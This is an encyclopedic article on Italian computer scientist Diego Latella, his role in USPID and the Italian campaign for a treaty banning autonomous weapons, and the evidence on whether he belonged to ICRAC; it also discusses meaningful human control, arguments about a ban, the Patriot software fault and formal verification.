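# Diego Latella, ICRAC and the campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty

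## Who Diego Latella is, and what is known of the link with ICRAC

Diego Latella is an Italian computer scientist who spent most of their career at the National Research Council (CNR) in Pisa and led the Italian Union of Scientists for Disarmament (USPID) for about a decade. In 2019 Latella helped launch an appeal by Italian researchers for a binding treaty against autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets on their own once switched on. Two of Latella's partners in that appeal belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small international group of experts that has worked for arms control on military robots since 2009. As of December 2026, no known member list or biography shows that Latella ever belonged to ICRAC, and the documents most likely to mention membership do not.

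### Career

Latella graduated in computer science with honours from the University of Pisa in 1983, stayed on for two years as an associate researcher and joined CNR in 1986. These dates come from *Diego Latella*, an undated profile by Science in the net and the fullest account of Latella's career. Latella became a senior researcher in the formal methods laboratory of ISTI, CNR's institute for information science, and also lectured at the University of Pisa from 1988 to 2008.

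Latella's field is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a written specification. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system, such as a map of its possible states and the steps between them, and proves that a property holds in every state the model can reach. Testing, by comparison, checks only a selection of inputs. Latella worked mostly on concurrent systems, where many components run at once and their steps can interleave in far more orders than anyone could test. Some of the research added timing and probability to the models, so that an engineer can work out how likely a failure is as well as whether it can happen. CNR's publication record, *LATELLA, DIEGO*, lists papers of this kind up to 2024. Latella signed an e-mail in March 2023 as a senior researcher, but by November 2024 ISTI-CNR's page *Diego Latella* gave the title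 "ISTI Friend", which suggests that Latella had left the regular staff.

Alongside this work, Latella taught undergraduate courses on the ethical and social responsibility of computer professionals. They also belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American association. According to Science in the net, Latella is convinced that researchers hold a privileged position and are therefore responsible for how their results affect society.

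Latella acted on that conviction through USPID. The association dates its founding to 1982, although one founder, in recollections published by USPID (2023), dates the founding act to 1983. The founders adapted the name of the American Union of Concerned Scientists, dropping "concerned" because the Italian word would have meant "worried". Espinoza (2026), in *L’Unione degli scienziati per il disarmo e il pacifismo italiano*, places the founding in the Euromissile crisis, the dispute of the early 1980s over new nuclear missiles in Europe. Nuclear arms have remained central to USPID's work, to which Latella brought a computer scientist's interests. Latella also sat on the board of ISODARCO, a school on disarmament and conflict that dates from 1966, and helped organise its courses on cyberwar.

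Latella became national secretary of USPID in 2010 or 2011 and left the post between October 2019 and December 2021. USPID's *Short Biographies* (2019), written for a conference that October, lists Latella as secretary "since 2010", but gives the term of Latella's predecessor, the physicist Nicola Cufaro Petroni, as 2002 to 2011. By December 2021, Latella (2021), in *Convegno Virtuale Castiglioncello Sabato 11 Dicembre 2021*, was circulating a conference programme that had the physicist Francesco Forti in the chair as national secretary. Forti still held the post in October 2025, and Latella sat on the organising committee of that year's conference, according to USPID's *Conflicts, New Arms Races, and Nuclear Risks* (2025). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo* still lists Latella as the current secretary, but that entry is out of date.

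### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

A drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. A soldier launches it over a stretch of countryside, where it searches with its own sensors, compares what it detects with a stored profile of a tank and dives on the first match. The soldier chose the area and the type of target, but nobody chose that particular vehicle or checked whether it was a tank or a tractor.

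A missile-defence system is a borderline case. It can track an incoming missile by radar, calculate its course and, in automatic mode, fire an interceptor without waiting for an order, because the crew may have only seconds. The definition covers such a system if read literally. But the system guards a limited area and fires at missiles rather than people, and its crew can watch it and switch it off.

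In October 2010, a majority at an experts' workshop in Berlin endorsed the Berlin Statement, which ICRAC publishes alongside its *Mission Statement* (2009). The Berlin Statement holds that it is unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force in war. It accepts that a treaty may make exceptions where automation "has long been customary", or where there is a compelling case that people need it for protection from immediate threats. Missile defence seems to fit, though the statement names no system and leaves exact definitions to treaty negotiators. The endorsers also reject the argument that robots must be free to use force on their own to defend themselves.

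The 2019 appeal, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate*, has a narrower definition. Its promoters, including Latella, describe fully autonomous weapons as able to select and attack a target "without being subject to meaningful human control" (in translation). Under that wording, the ban might not cover a defensive battery with an alert and competent crew, so its scope depends a good deal on what meaningful human control requires.

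Meaningful human control is the demand that a person understand, decide on and answer for each use of force, rather than just formally approve it. Suppose an operator sees a marked square on a screen and has ten seconds to press "confirm", with no way to find out why the software marked it. The operator is part of the procedure, but the decision has in practice already been made. For the control to be meaningful, the operator would need to know what the target is, have enough time and information to refuse, and bear responsibility for the result. A missile-defence crew meets this demand only in part. It understands the system and can stop it, but makes its main decision in advance, when it turns on the automatic mode, rather than at each shot.

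Responsibility is a large part of the case for the demand. The endorsers of the Berlin Statement want at least one human being to be personally and legally accountable for every decision to use force. The promoters of the 2019 appeal warn that autonomous weapons can break the chain of command through which courts identify those responsible for war crimes. Even people who want a treaty disagree about how much control is enough. In August 2019, ICRAC released a working paper on this question by two of Latella's Italian colleagues, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini.

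### ICRAC, the campaign and the talks in Geneva

Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded ICRAC in Sheffield in September 2009. In their mission statement, they asked the international community to start discussing arms control for military robots. They wanted the discussion to consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people", as well as limiting the range and weapons of remotely operated drones and banning nuclear weapons on unmanned systems and robot weapons in space. The treaty demand of later years is considerably narrower and concerns only autonomy.

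ICRAC drew in scientists from outside the group with a public call, *The Scientists' Call*, which Sauer (2012) posted on its website. The signatories argued that there was no clear scientific evidence that robot weapons could identify targets or judge proportionate force accurately enough to comply with the law of war. They also worried that weapons run by complex algorithms could interact unpredictably and start or escalate a conflict. By October 2013 the call had 272 signatures from 37 countries, according to ICRAC (2018). Signing it did not make anyone a member of ICRAC.

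In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, with ICRAC as a founding member. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, wanted an international treaty and national laws to pre-emptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). Under Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021), a steering committee approves organisations' applications for membership, while individuals may endorse the call for a treaty.

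Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo, the Italian peace and disarmament network, represents the coalition in Italy. Francesco Vignarca coordinated its predecessor, Rete Italiana per il Disarmo, from 2004 to 2020, according to C7's *Francesco Vignarca*. The older name appears on the 2019 appeal. Archivio Disarmo, a disarmament research institute in Rome, also takes part in the Italian campaign. USPID appears to count itself a member of the campaign as well, but the relevant sentence in its self-description is garbled.

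All of these groups have focused much of their effort on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. The states decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up a new protocol. In November 2013 they agreed to begin talks on autonomous weapons, a decision that ICRAC called historic. The work later passed to a Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in Geneva and is open to all CCW states.

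The Italian groups are linked to ICRAC largely through personal ties, most importantly through Tamburrini. According to the Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin, he is a member of ICRAC and ISODARCO and sits on USPID's scientific board. He and Latella have worked together repeatedly. Both gave interviews for a Swiss radio documentary on autonomous weapons in March 2018, which is on the reading list in USPID's *Computers*. They also wrote a chapter on artificial intelligence with the physicist Gian Piero Siroli, published in 2023 in *Caratteristiche, prospettive e problematicità dell’Intelligenza Artificiale*. All three later belonged to the research group behind *Lo stato dell’Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2025), a report that Archivio Disarmo produced with USPID.

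### The evidence on membership

ICRAC's own membership lists suggest that Latella is not a member himself, since he appears on neither of the two lists found. The September 2025 list, from when Asaro was chair, has 38 members including officers, and the two from Italian universities are Amoroso and Tamburrini. Both are also on an older, undated list of 34 members from when Sharkey was chair. Everyone on the older list is also on the newer one, so ICRAC seems to keep its members for a long time. This makes it less likely that Latella joined and left between the two lists.

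The 2019 appeal is the best evidence for the period of the campaign, because it lists its promoters with their affiliations. Amoroso and Tamburrini each appear with their university and ICRAC, while Latella appears with CNR and USPID. If he had been an ICRAC member at the time, he would have had strong reason to include it, since the appeal was on the subject ICRAC exists to address.

Tamburrini's biography for USPID's October 2019 conference lists both ICRAC and USPID. Latella's lists USPID, ISODARCO and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, but not ICRAC. The longer profile of Latella by Science in the net lists many associations, including specialist working groups on industrial uses of formal methods, but it doesn't mention ICRAC either.

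Later sources provide less information. The trade union USB, which organised a debate on war and research in Pisa, apparently in June 2024, lists Latella as a speaker under CNR and USPID. Archivio Disarmo's *IRIAD Review* (2024) lists Latella on its academic board under CNR alone. Latella's e-mail signature of March 2023 also includes only CNR bodies, but it omits USPID too, so the absence of ICRAC means little.

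ICRAC does not appear to publish any admission rules, so these cannot settle the question. Its leadership includes a membership secretary, Rune Saugmann Andersen, so there is some formal process. ICRAC also invites the public to join a "Network of Supporters and Activists", so a person could support it for years, and write with its members, without becoming a member.

The similarity between the abbreviations ICRAC and ICRC may add to the confusion. In May 2021 Latella circulated *ICRC POSITION ON AUTONOMOUS WEAPON SYSTEMS* on a mailing list (Latella, 2021). The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, a different organisation from ICRAC.

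None of this proves that Latella was never a member. The lists show only who belonged when they were last edited, so neither would include someone who left before the older list or joined after September 2025. People also sometimes leave affiliations out of their biographies.

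## The Italian campaign and the researchers' appeal, 2018–2019

Rete Italiana per il Disarmo was running the international campaign in Italy by November 2013, the year the campaign launched, according to the group's *Note sulla campagna “Stop Killer Robots”* (2013). The Italian campaign against landmines gave it practical help. Some organisations in the coalition had already helped to win bans on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They treated the laser ban as a precedent for acting early, because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used the weapons.

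Latella's earliest documented contribution is an interview for Marco Pagani's documentary *L'arma che uccideva da sola* ("The weapon that killed on its own"), which Swiss public radio broadcast on 29 March 2018 in its series *Il giardino di Albert*. Pagani also interviewed Tamburrini. USPID's reading list includes no transcript or summary of either interview.

Two weeks later the CCW states finished a round of talks in Geneva. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti had joined the states asking for a ban, bringing the total to 26, although China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States refused to start negotiations. Rete Italiana per il Disarmo's *Dal dibattito in sede ONU forte convergenza* (2018) reported that the coalition still called for a treaty by the end of 2019.

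The Italian groups then took the matter to their own parliament, which in December 2017 had declined to pass deputy Stefano Quintarelli's motion for a ban. On 5 July 2018 Rete Italiana per il Disarmo and USPID held a seminar in a parliamentary building in Rome, with help from Archivio Disarmo. USPID's programme, *Killer robots* (2018), lists Latella, then its national secretary, as introducing and chairing the first panel. Tamburrini, Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Raul Caruso of the Catholic University of Milan spoke on how fully autonomous weapons affect legal norms, rights, the economy, ethics and warfare. A second panel, with Vignarca and members of parliament, discussed what position Italy should take, as the government had so far called a ban premature.

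The programme is good evidence of Latella's standing in the campaign, but weak evidence of Latella's views, because a chair mostly asks other people questions. The following year's appeal is more informative about those views, though it is a joint text.

### The 2019 appeal

Latella, Amoroso, Tamburrini and Vignarca promoted the appeal in the name of researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics, computer science and related fields. It is unclear who drafted which passage, so no phrase can safely be attributed to Latella.

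The promoters begin by welcoming Italy's plans for AI research and list national defence among the fields that AI could improve, so they are not objecting to military AI as such. They write that autonomous weapons are at an early stage and that there is still time, but not much, to stop the race to build them.

The researchers ask the Italian government and parliament to take a firm stand against autonomous weapons, at home and in diplomatic forums, starting with the CCW meeting in Geneva on 25–29 March 2019. They also ask Italy to join the states and parliaments that already support a binding international treaty to ban the weapons. They leave open whether the ban should be a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty.

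Rete Italiana per il Disarmo invited researchers to sign by e-mail. The published text names only the four promoters, and no known source gives the number of signatures, so the appeal is not a measure of opinion among Italian researchers.

No other open letter on autonomous weapons is known to carry Latella's signature. Tamburrini and several colleagues from Naples signed the Scientists' Call, but Latella's name is not on ICRAC's list. A much larger letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), followed in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published it on its website, where it gathered more than 34,000 signatures. The institute also ran a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018. There is no confirmation that Latella signed either.

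The signatories of the 2015 letter wanted a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and they based their case almost entirely on the danger of an arms race. The Italian promoters did not limit their demand to offensive weapons, and they also gave several moral and legal reasons.

### Would the arguments hold for a perfect machine?

Some of these reasons depend on what machines cannot yet do. Others would hold even if a weapon identified every target correctly and did exactly what its users intended. The difference matters because a treaty is supposed to last, and arguments based on technical limits may stop applying as machines improve.

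The campaign's notes of 2013 explain the claim that autonomous weapons gravely threaten respect for humanitarian law. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, which is hard when fighters wear no uniform and can be identified only by their behavior. An attacker must also refrain when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Rete Italiana per il Disarmo doubted that anyone could program a machine to do either reliably. This argument depends on the limits of technology, so it would not apply to a perfect machine used by a law-abiding army, and its supporters have to make the case again for every new generation of weapons. It is still fairly strong for real machines, because there is no agreed scale for weighing a child's life against a destroyed radar station, and so no simple test that a machine could pass.

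The promoters' warning about a broken chain of command applies mainly to malfunctions. If a weapon attacks a hospital that nobody told it to attack, the fault might lie with the commander, the programmer or the maker of a sensor. The campaigners of 2013 argued that responsibility matters because people are more careful when they expect to answer for their acts, and because victims deserve to have someone acknowledge the wrong. With a perfect machine, responsibility would be clear because the user would have intended every attack. But even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would cause some deaths for which nobody was clearly to blame. Lawmakers could partly solve this problem by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do, but a court will hesitate to convict a commander of a war crime over an unforeseeable malfunction.

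The objection to letting machines decide over life and death concerns who makes the decision, so if it is sound, it applies even to a perfect machine. Its weak point is the word "decide". A commander who launches a drone to hunt tanks has made a decision, and one may ask why that is worse than firing artillery at a grid square, where nobody picks the individual victims either. Supporters of the objection can answer that the gunner at least judges a particular place at a particular moment, while the drone's user leaves that judgement to software. Whether this difference matters enough morally to support the objection is perhaps the deepest disagreement in the debate.

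A related point is that potential victims can no longer appeal to the humanity they share with their enemy. This moral objection would also apply to a perfect machine, unless the machine could feel sympathy. The claim is more open to challenge when it concerns consequences, because engineers could program a weapon to spare anyone who surrenders, even without pity, while frightened or angry soldiers sometimes shoot. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges all the arguments that fault the weapons for not being human, whether they appeal to duty or to results.

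However, one version of the argument gets stronger as the weapons improve. The campaigners of 2013 pointed out that even loyal troops may desert a ruler who orders them to fire on their own people. A weapon that works exactly as its user intends would always carry out that order.

Finally, the promoters fear that autonomous weapons will speed up conflicts and escalate hostilities among themselves beyond human understanding or control. Better technology would do little to prevent this. Two rival systems could each work flawlessly and still provoke each other into fighting, because each side keeps its software secret and neither can test how the two will interact. Faster machines would leave even less time to intervene. This argument looks the most robust of the five, since it depends on neither a faulty machine nor a contested view of human dignity.

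### Objections to a ban

Larry Lewis, who advised the US State Department on protecting civilians and sat in the American delegation at the UN talks, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2020 that supporters of a ban were "in some respects raising a false alarm". Slashdot's *Killer Robots Reconsidered* quotes the passage. Lewis's central point is that AI weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had expressed the same hope in HuffPost's *How can we improve the act of killing?*, provided that the systems are well designed and armies use them only where they are suitable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015) that machines do not suffer from fatigue or combat stress. Major Kathleen McKendrick also opposed a ban in *Banning Autonomous Weapons Is Not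 the Answer*, a comment for the British institute Chatham House in May 2018.

USPID put both Lewis's article and McKendrick's on its reading list. In *Focus on Human Control*, Latella (2020) sent a mailing list the link to an international panel's report and added that the same link was on USPID's page. That page also included the opposing case.

The objection about civilian harm is serious. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer bystanders than a tired soldier, more bystanders would die under a ban, and anyone who defends the ban on grounds of dignity has to accept those deaths openly. Supporters have tried to show that defending a ban doesn't require accepting more deaths.

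Their best reply is that most of the benefit does not require autonomy. Rete Italiana per il Disarmo argued in 2013 that semi-autonomous weapons might process data just as quickly and keep soldiers just as safe, while a person still judged each use of force. Software does not need to control the weapon to warn an operator that there is a school next to the target. The Pentagon's own claim, quoted in Project Ploughshares' *The military, AI, and why it’s time to worry*, fits this reply rather well. The department expects AI to protect civilians by "improving the accuracy of military assessments" and making missions more precise, and a human commander can use a better assessment as well as a machine can. The reply fails only where the benefit comes from speed itself, as in missile defence.

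A second answer is that total harm could rise even if each attack does less harm. Lewis and Arkin compare the harm done by a machine with the harm done by a soldier in the same situation, but a government that can attack without risking its own troops may attack more often. The signatories of the 2015 letter accepted that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties, but warned that it also lowers the threshold for going to battle. A rise in total harm is plausible, but it is a forecast, as is the hope of fewer civilian deaths.

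It also matters who ends up with the weapons. Arkin assumes a careful army in setting his condition, but the 2015 signatories expected autonomous weapons to become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov, and to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. Opponents can reply that such people will ignore a treaty. The campaigners answered in 2013 that a treaty could restrict supply by covering production and transfer, which the ordinary laws of war do not address. They also preferred a ban to regulation because they thought that once armies were allowed to own the weapons, the weapons would spread and some owners would disregard the rules for using them.

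The supporters' position is weaker here than they acknowledge. Blinding lasers are a distinct device, whereas autonomy can be a software function in an otherwise ordinary weapon, which makes it harder to define and much harder to inspect. Mary Wareham, then the coalition's coordinator, described the threat as conventional weapons with autonomy that were "beginning to sneak in". The five states that refused negotiations in April 2018 also include several of the world's leading military powers. A ban without them might still stigmatize the weapons, but it would leave much of the technology outside the treaty.

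Together, the objections weaken the argument from humanitarian law most, but they do little to address the fear of runaway escalation. They also allow for a compromise in which states permit some autonomy but insist on human control where it matters.

### From a principle to rules

That course requires a clearer idea of meaningful human control. *The Ethical and Legal Implications of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, records that the phrase entered the debate in April 2013 in a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. The phrase became popular partly because it was vague. At the March 2019 CCW meeting, which the Italian appeal had anticipated, Asaro told delegates on ICRAC's behalf that states wanting genuine human control would, by definition, not use autonomous weapons.

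Amoroso and Tamburrini took a more flexible approach in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), which they wrote for the next CCW meeting, in August 2019 (Asaro, *ICRAC Releases New Report on Meaningful Human Control*, 2019). They started from the purposes of human control and used them to work out how much control each weapon needs.

On their account, the person in control has three jobs. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone a court can hold responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives. These correspond closely to the appeal's concerns about the laws of war, responsibility and life-and-death decisions.

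To do these jobs well, the operator needs suitable training and a weapon whose design makes its workings understandable. The amount of control is a separate matter, for which the two scholars adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
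4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can call it off.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

"If-then" rules match weapons to levels of control. The "if" part describes the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works, including whether it attacks people or only objects, whether civilians may be nearby and whether its software keeps learning. The "then" part states the level of control that the law should require. The same weapon could therefore need stricter control in a city than on the open sea.

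The stricter levels apply by default because nobody can foresee every behaviour of such weapons. In their 2021 article *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini allow exceptions only if states agree on them internationally and list them explicitly. States would have to share the belief that the person can do all three jobs with less control in those cases.

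A missile-defence battery is an obvious candidate for such an exception, and since its crew can switch it off, the fourth level might be enough. The tank-hunting drone is at the fifth level and would be unlawful without a specific exception. The scheme avoids a problem in the appeal, which made the ban depend on meaningful human control without defining it. It also avoids a long quarrel over which weapons count as autonomous, since the rules apply to all weapons.

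Human psychology can still undermine the scheme. A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018) gives three reasons why meaningful control may be unattainable: people's cognitive limits when they work with computers, the way algorithms reach decisions, and the speed of the systems. An operator with two seconds to cancel an attack has almost no control, even though the scheme counts this as the fourth level. Training and better displays can help with the first two problems but do little about speed. States would have to slow the weapon down, ban it, or admit that nobody controls the individual shot.

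Inspection is also difficult, because a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that does not and differ only by a single software setting. A treaty based on levels of control would need a way to check that setting, or records of what the operator did.

Latella followed this work but did not co-write any of it. In 2021 Latella recommended another article by the two scholars to the same mailing list, *In Search of the 'Human Element'*, about the international debate over regulating autonomous weapons. The message gives the title and link without commenting on the argument, so it shows interest in their approach but not whether Latella agreed with it.

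## Latella's later writing on whether military software can be trusted, 2020–2025

After the 2019 appeal, Latella wrote less about what states should forbid and more about whether anyone can rely on the software in weapons. This interest was older and much closer to their own research. In 2006 they had published an article in the Italian science magazine *Sapere* about the Patriot missile-defence system in the 1991 Gulf War, where a software fault contributed to the deaths of 28 soldiers.

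### The 2020 report and the 2021 article

In July 2020 Archivio Disarmo published a report on lethal autonomous weapons and on what Italy and Europe could do to bring about an international agreement. USPID says that it collaborated on the institute's research and that the Italian foreign ministry promoted the work.

It is unclear whether Latella wrote any of the report. According to Archivio Disarmo's statement of the project's costs, *Rendicontazione dettagliata delle spese* (2021), the ministry contributed €15,000 of the roughly €20,100 spent. The institute paid six named researchers, none of them Latella, and paid USPID €4,000 for collaborating on the research, without specifying who did that work. Latella is an obvious candidate, but when they cited the report in 2025, they named only the institute as its author.

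The next publication, "Sicurezza informatica, armi nucleari e stabilità strategica" ("Computer security, nuclear weapons and strategic stability"), is certainly Latella's and appeared in the institute's journal, *IRIAD Review*, in spring 2021. Latella later cited it to support the claim that military systems have the same kinds of weakness as civilian ones. In May 2021 Latella was among the opening speakers at a webinar on the same subject, according to the *WEBINAR ANNOUNCEMENT* from GI-STS, an interdisciplinary group at CNR in Pisa that studies science, technology and society.

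### Machine learning on the battlefield

Latella's most direct treatment of autonomous weapons in these years is a chapter written with Siroli and Tamburrini for Farruggia's *Dai droni alle armi autonome* ("From drones to autonomous weapons", 2023). The chapter deals mainly with machine learning, in which programmers write a procedure for extracting the rules for a task from data, rather than writing the rules themselves.

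Their example is a program that reads handwritten digits. Its training data is a large table that pairs each image with the right answer. The computer treats an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot, and adjusts the program's many internal settings until its errors on the table are as small as possible. Engineers then test the program on images that were not in the table.

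This method has several problems when applied to weapons. The program can only be as good as its data, and accurate, representative data is especially hard to collect on a battlefield. Because the settings are adjusted automatically, even the programmers cannot explain why a given image produces a given answer. The program can also make bizarre errors. In one experiment, a program classified a school bus as an ostrich after changes to the image that were too slight to matter to a person. An enemy could exploit such weaknesses, or tamper with the training data so that a sensor identifies a friend as an enemy.

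The authors conclude that nobody should tolerate such behaviour in a system that selects and destroys targets. They find it hard to imagine that AI "at the current state of the art" (in translation) could make life-and-death decisions without meaningful human control, for technical as well as ethical and legal reasons. They call for a thorough discussion of military AI, its risks and its governance, but not for a treaty. Fabrizio Battistelli, who directed the 2025 report, does call for a ban in a single-authored chapter of the same book.

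The phrase about the state of the art limits the argument, part of which is already out of date. The authors wrote that AI systems performed well only on narrow tasks and could not apply knowledge from one field to another, which is no longer true of the leading models. Their points about opacity and deliberate deception hold up better, because an enemy will keep looking for ways to fool even a much more capable system. Defenders of the weapons can answer that soldiers are also easy to fool, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every other copy, while soldiers differ from one another.

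### How a small fault can disable a weapon

Latella alone wrote "La sicurezza informatica nei sistemi militari" ("Computer security in military systems"), the third chapter of the 2025 report by Battistelli and colleagues. The foreign ministry helped fund the report, but the positions in it are the authors' own.

The chapter begins with the complexity of digital systems, which, together with often inadequate methods for building them, has made malfunctions more likely. An attacker can use a malfunction to break into a system, steal or alter data, or shut the system down. Hostile suppliers can also plant malicious software during production. If the computer controls a physical process, an attack can also cause physical damage, as Stuxnet did at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

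For economic reasons, manufacturers mostly wait until somebody reports a security weakness and then issue a correction, which can introduce new weaknesses. Whoever finds a weakness may also keep it secret and use it in a cyber weapon, or sell it.

The Patriot case, which the chapter includes only as further reading, shows how much harm a software fault can do even when nobody attacks the system. On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery that should have defended Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

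The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, which made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds.

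This mattered because of how the radar followed a target. After a first detection, the software predicted where the missile would be next and examined only a window around that point. If it found nothing there, it treated the first detection as a false alarm. The US Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calculated in 1992 how far the window moved:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
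|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The auditors estimated that the system would lose its target after running for about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The software needed the difference between two times, so a clock error would have done little harm if it had affected every calculation equally. But the mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the software, so the errors no longer cancelled out. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. The army had warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

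### What a mathematical proof guarantees

Latella proposes building in reliability and security from the start, with methods that include formal verification. He acknowledges that companies often consider this too expensive, so only a few sectors use it throughout development. He also finds it worrying that makers of new AI hardware and software do not seem to design for security in this way.

One of the exceptions Latella cites is Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2018 that it came under cyber attack during a test flight, from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

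The protection came from seL4, a small program at the core of the operating system. It controls which parts of the computer's memory each of the other programs may use. Its developers had proved that its code meets its specification and stops programs from interfering with one another without permission. The proof rules out whole classes of attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

It does so only if the hardware works correctly and the specification describes what the users really need. The proof also did not cover all the software on the helicopter. The camera software could still contain any number of errors, and the verified core only stopped them from spreading.

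An attempted proof might have exposed the Patriot fault. If engineers had tried to prove that the clock error stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, they would have failed and found out why. But the army expected crews to move a battery every few hours. If the engineers had written that expectation into the specification, the proof could have succeeded even though the battery would still have failed at Dhahran.

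Autonomous weapons are harder to verify because a proof needs a precise specification, and people use machine learning mainly for tasks they cannot easily describe in logical rules. Engineers could prove that a hacked camera cannot take over the tank-hunting drone's steering, but not that the drone attacks only tanks, because nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a tank.

### Weaknesses in American weapons

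Most of Latella's evidence on existing military systems comes from the United States, where many documents are public. Latella sees no reason to think that other countries are in a better position, although data on them is harder to find.

In 2013 a Pentagon advisory board reported that the department's own hackers could disrupt every military exercise using quite simple tools. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found weaknesses in nearly all weapons under development that could endanger their missions. Many weapons also relied on commercial or open-source software and connected to outside networks.

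The GAO then checked whether the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons followed six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for security and monitoring risks continuously. The agency had fully adopted four of them for ordinary office and design computers, but by March 2022 it had adopted only one for the information technology in the weapons or in contact with them. Older warheads contain few digital parts, which limits the danger for now, but the agency expects to add weapons with more digital technology to the stockpile from 2030.

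The Pentagon also recorded about 12,000 cyber incidents between 2015 and 2021. The yearly number fell from 3,880 in 2015 to 948 in 2021, which could be a sign of improvement, but the records are too poor to be sure. The date of discovery was missing from 91% of the reports. Of 30 incidents that officials considered critical, 29 did not lead to the special report that should have informed commanders.

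These findings are strong evidence that military networks are insecure, but weaker evidence that the weapons would fail in battle. Testers look for weaknesses during development so that engineers can fix them, and most of the recorded incidents involved malicious software on the department's systems, which include much more than weapons.

Latella sees two ways in which this insecurity could raise the risk of nuclear war. The first is that a cyber attack could in principle provoke a nuclear response. The American nuclear policy reviews of 2018 and 2022 leave open such a response to a major non-nuclear attack, for example on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear command and warning systems, all of which depend on computers. The second is that a suspected intrusion could make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis. A cyber weapon can lie hidden for a long time, and its victim may be unable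 to identify the attacker. Leaders who suspect an intrusion may stop trusting their early-warning data and doubt that their own arsenal would survive a first strike.

### How far this supports a treaty

The 2025 chapter is about security and reliability and is not itself a case for a ban. Latella recommends better engineering and describes the GAO's recommendations for better management, so a government could accept every point and still decide to build autonomous weapons, but more carefully.

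The chapter offers supporters of a treaty some indirect help. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon relies on its software to carry out a decision made in advance, and an attacker who alters the software can change the outcome. A person who must approve each attack may notice that something is wrong. But such approval would not have helped at Dhahran, where the fault made the system miss a real target.

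Opponents can also apply the argument to remotely operated drones, which run on vulnerable software too and need a radio link that an enemy can jam or hijack. An autonomous drone can operate without that link, which is one of the main military reasons for building one.

Latella's field could be more useful to a treaty than the warnings in the chapter. The rule "no attack without an operator's approval" is precise enough for engineers to specify it and prove that a program follows it. Such a proof would help because two drones may differ only in a software setting, although inspectors would still have to confirm that the weapon in front of them runs the verified program. The proof would also not show whether the operator understood what they were approving, so it could establish formal control but not meaningful control.

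### The messages on the Nexa mailing list

Latella also shared much work by others on the mailing list of the Nexa Center, a research centre in Turin. Many of these messages contain little more than a title and a link. *LIMITS ON AUTONOMY IN WEAPON SYSTEMS* (Latella, 2020), for example, announces a report on human control by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross. In June 2025 Latella (2025) forwarded a SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation with only the note "FYI", and signed as retired from CNR.

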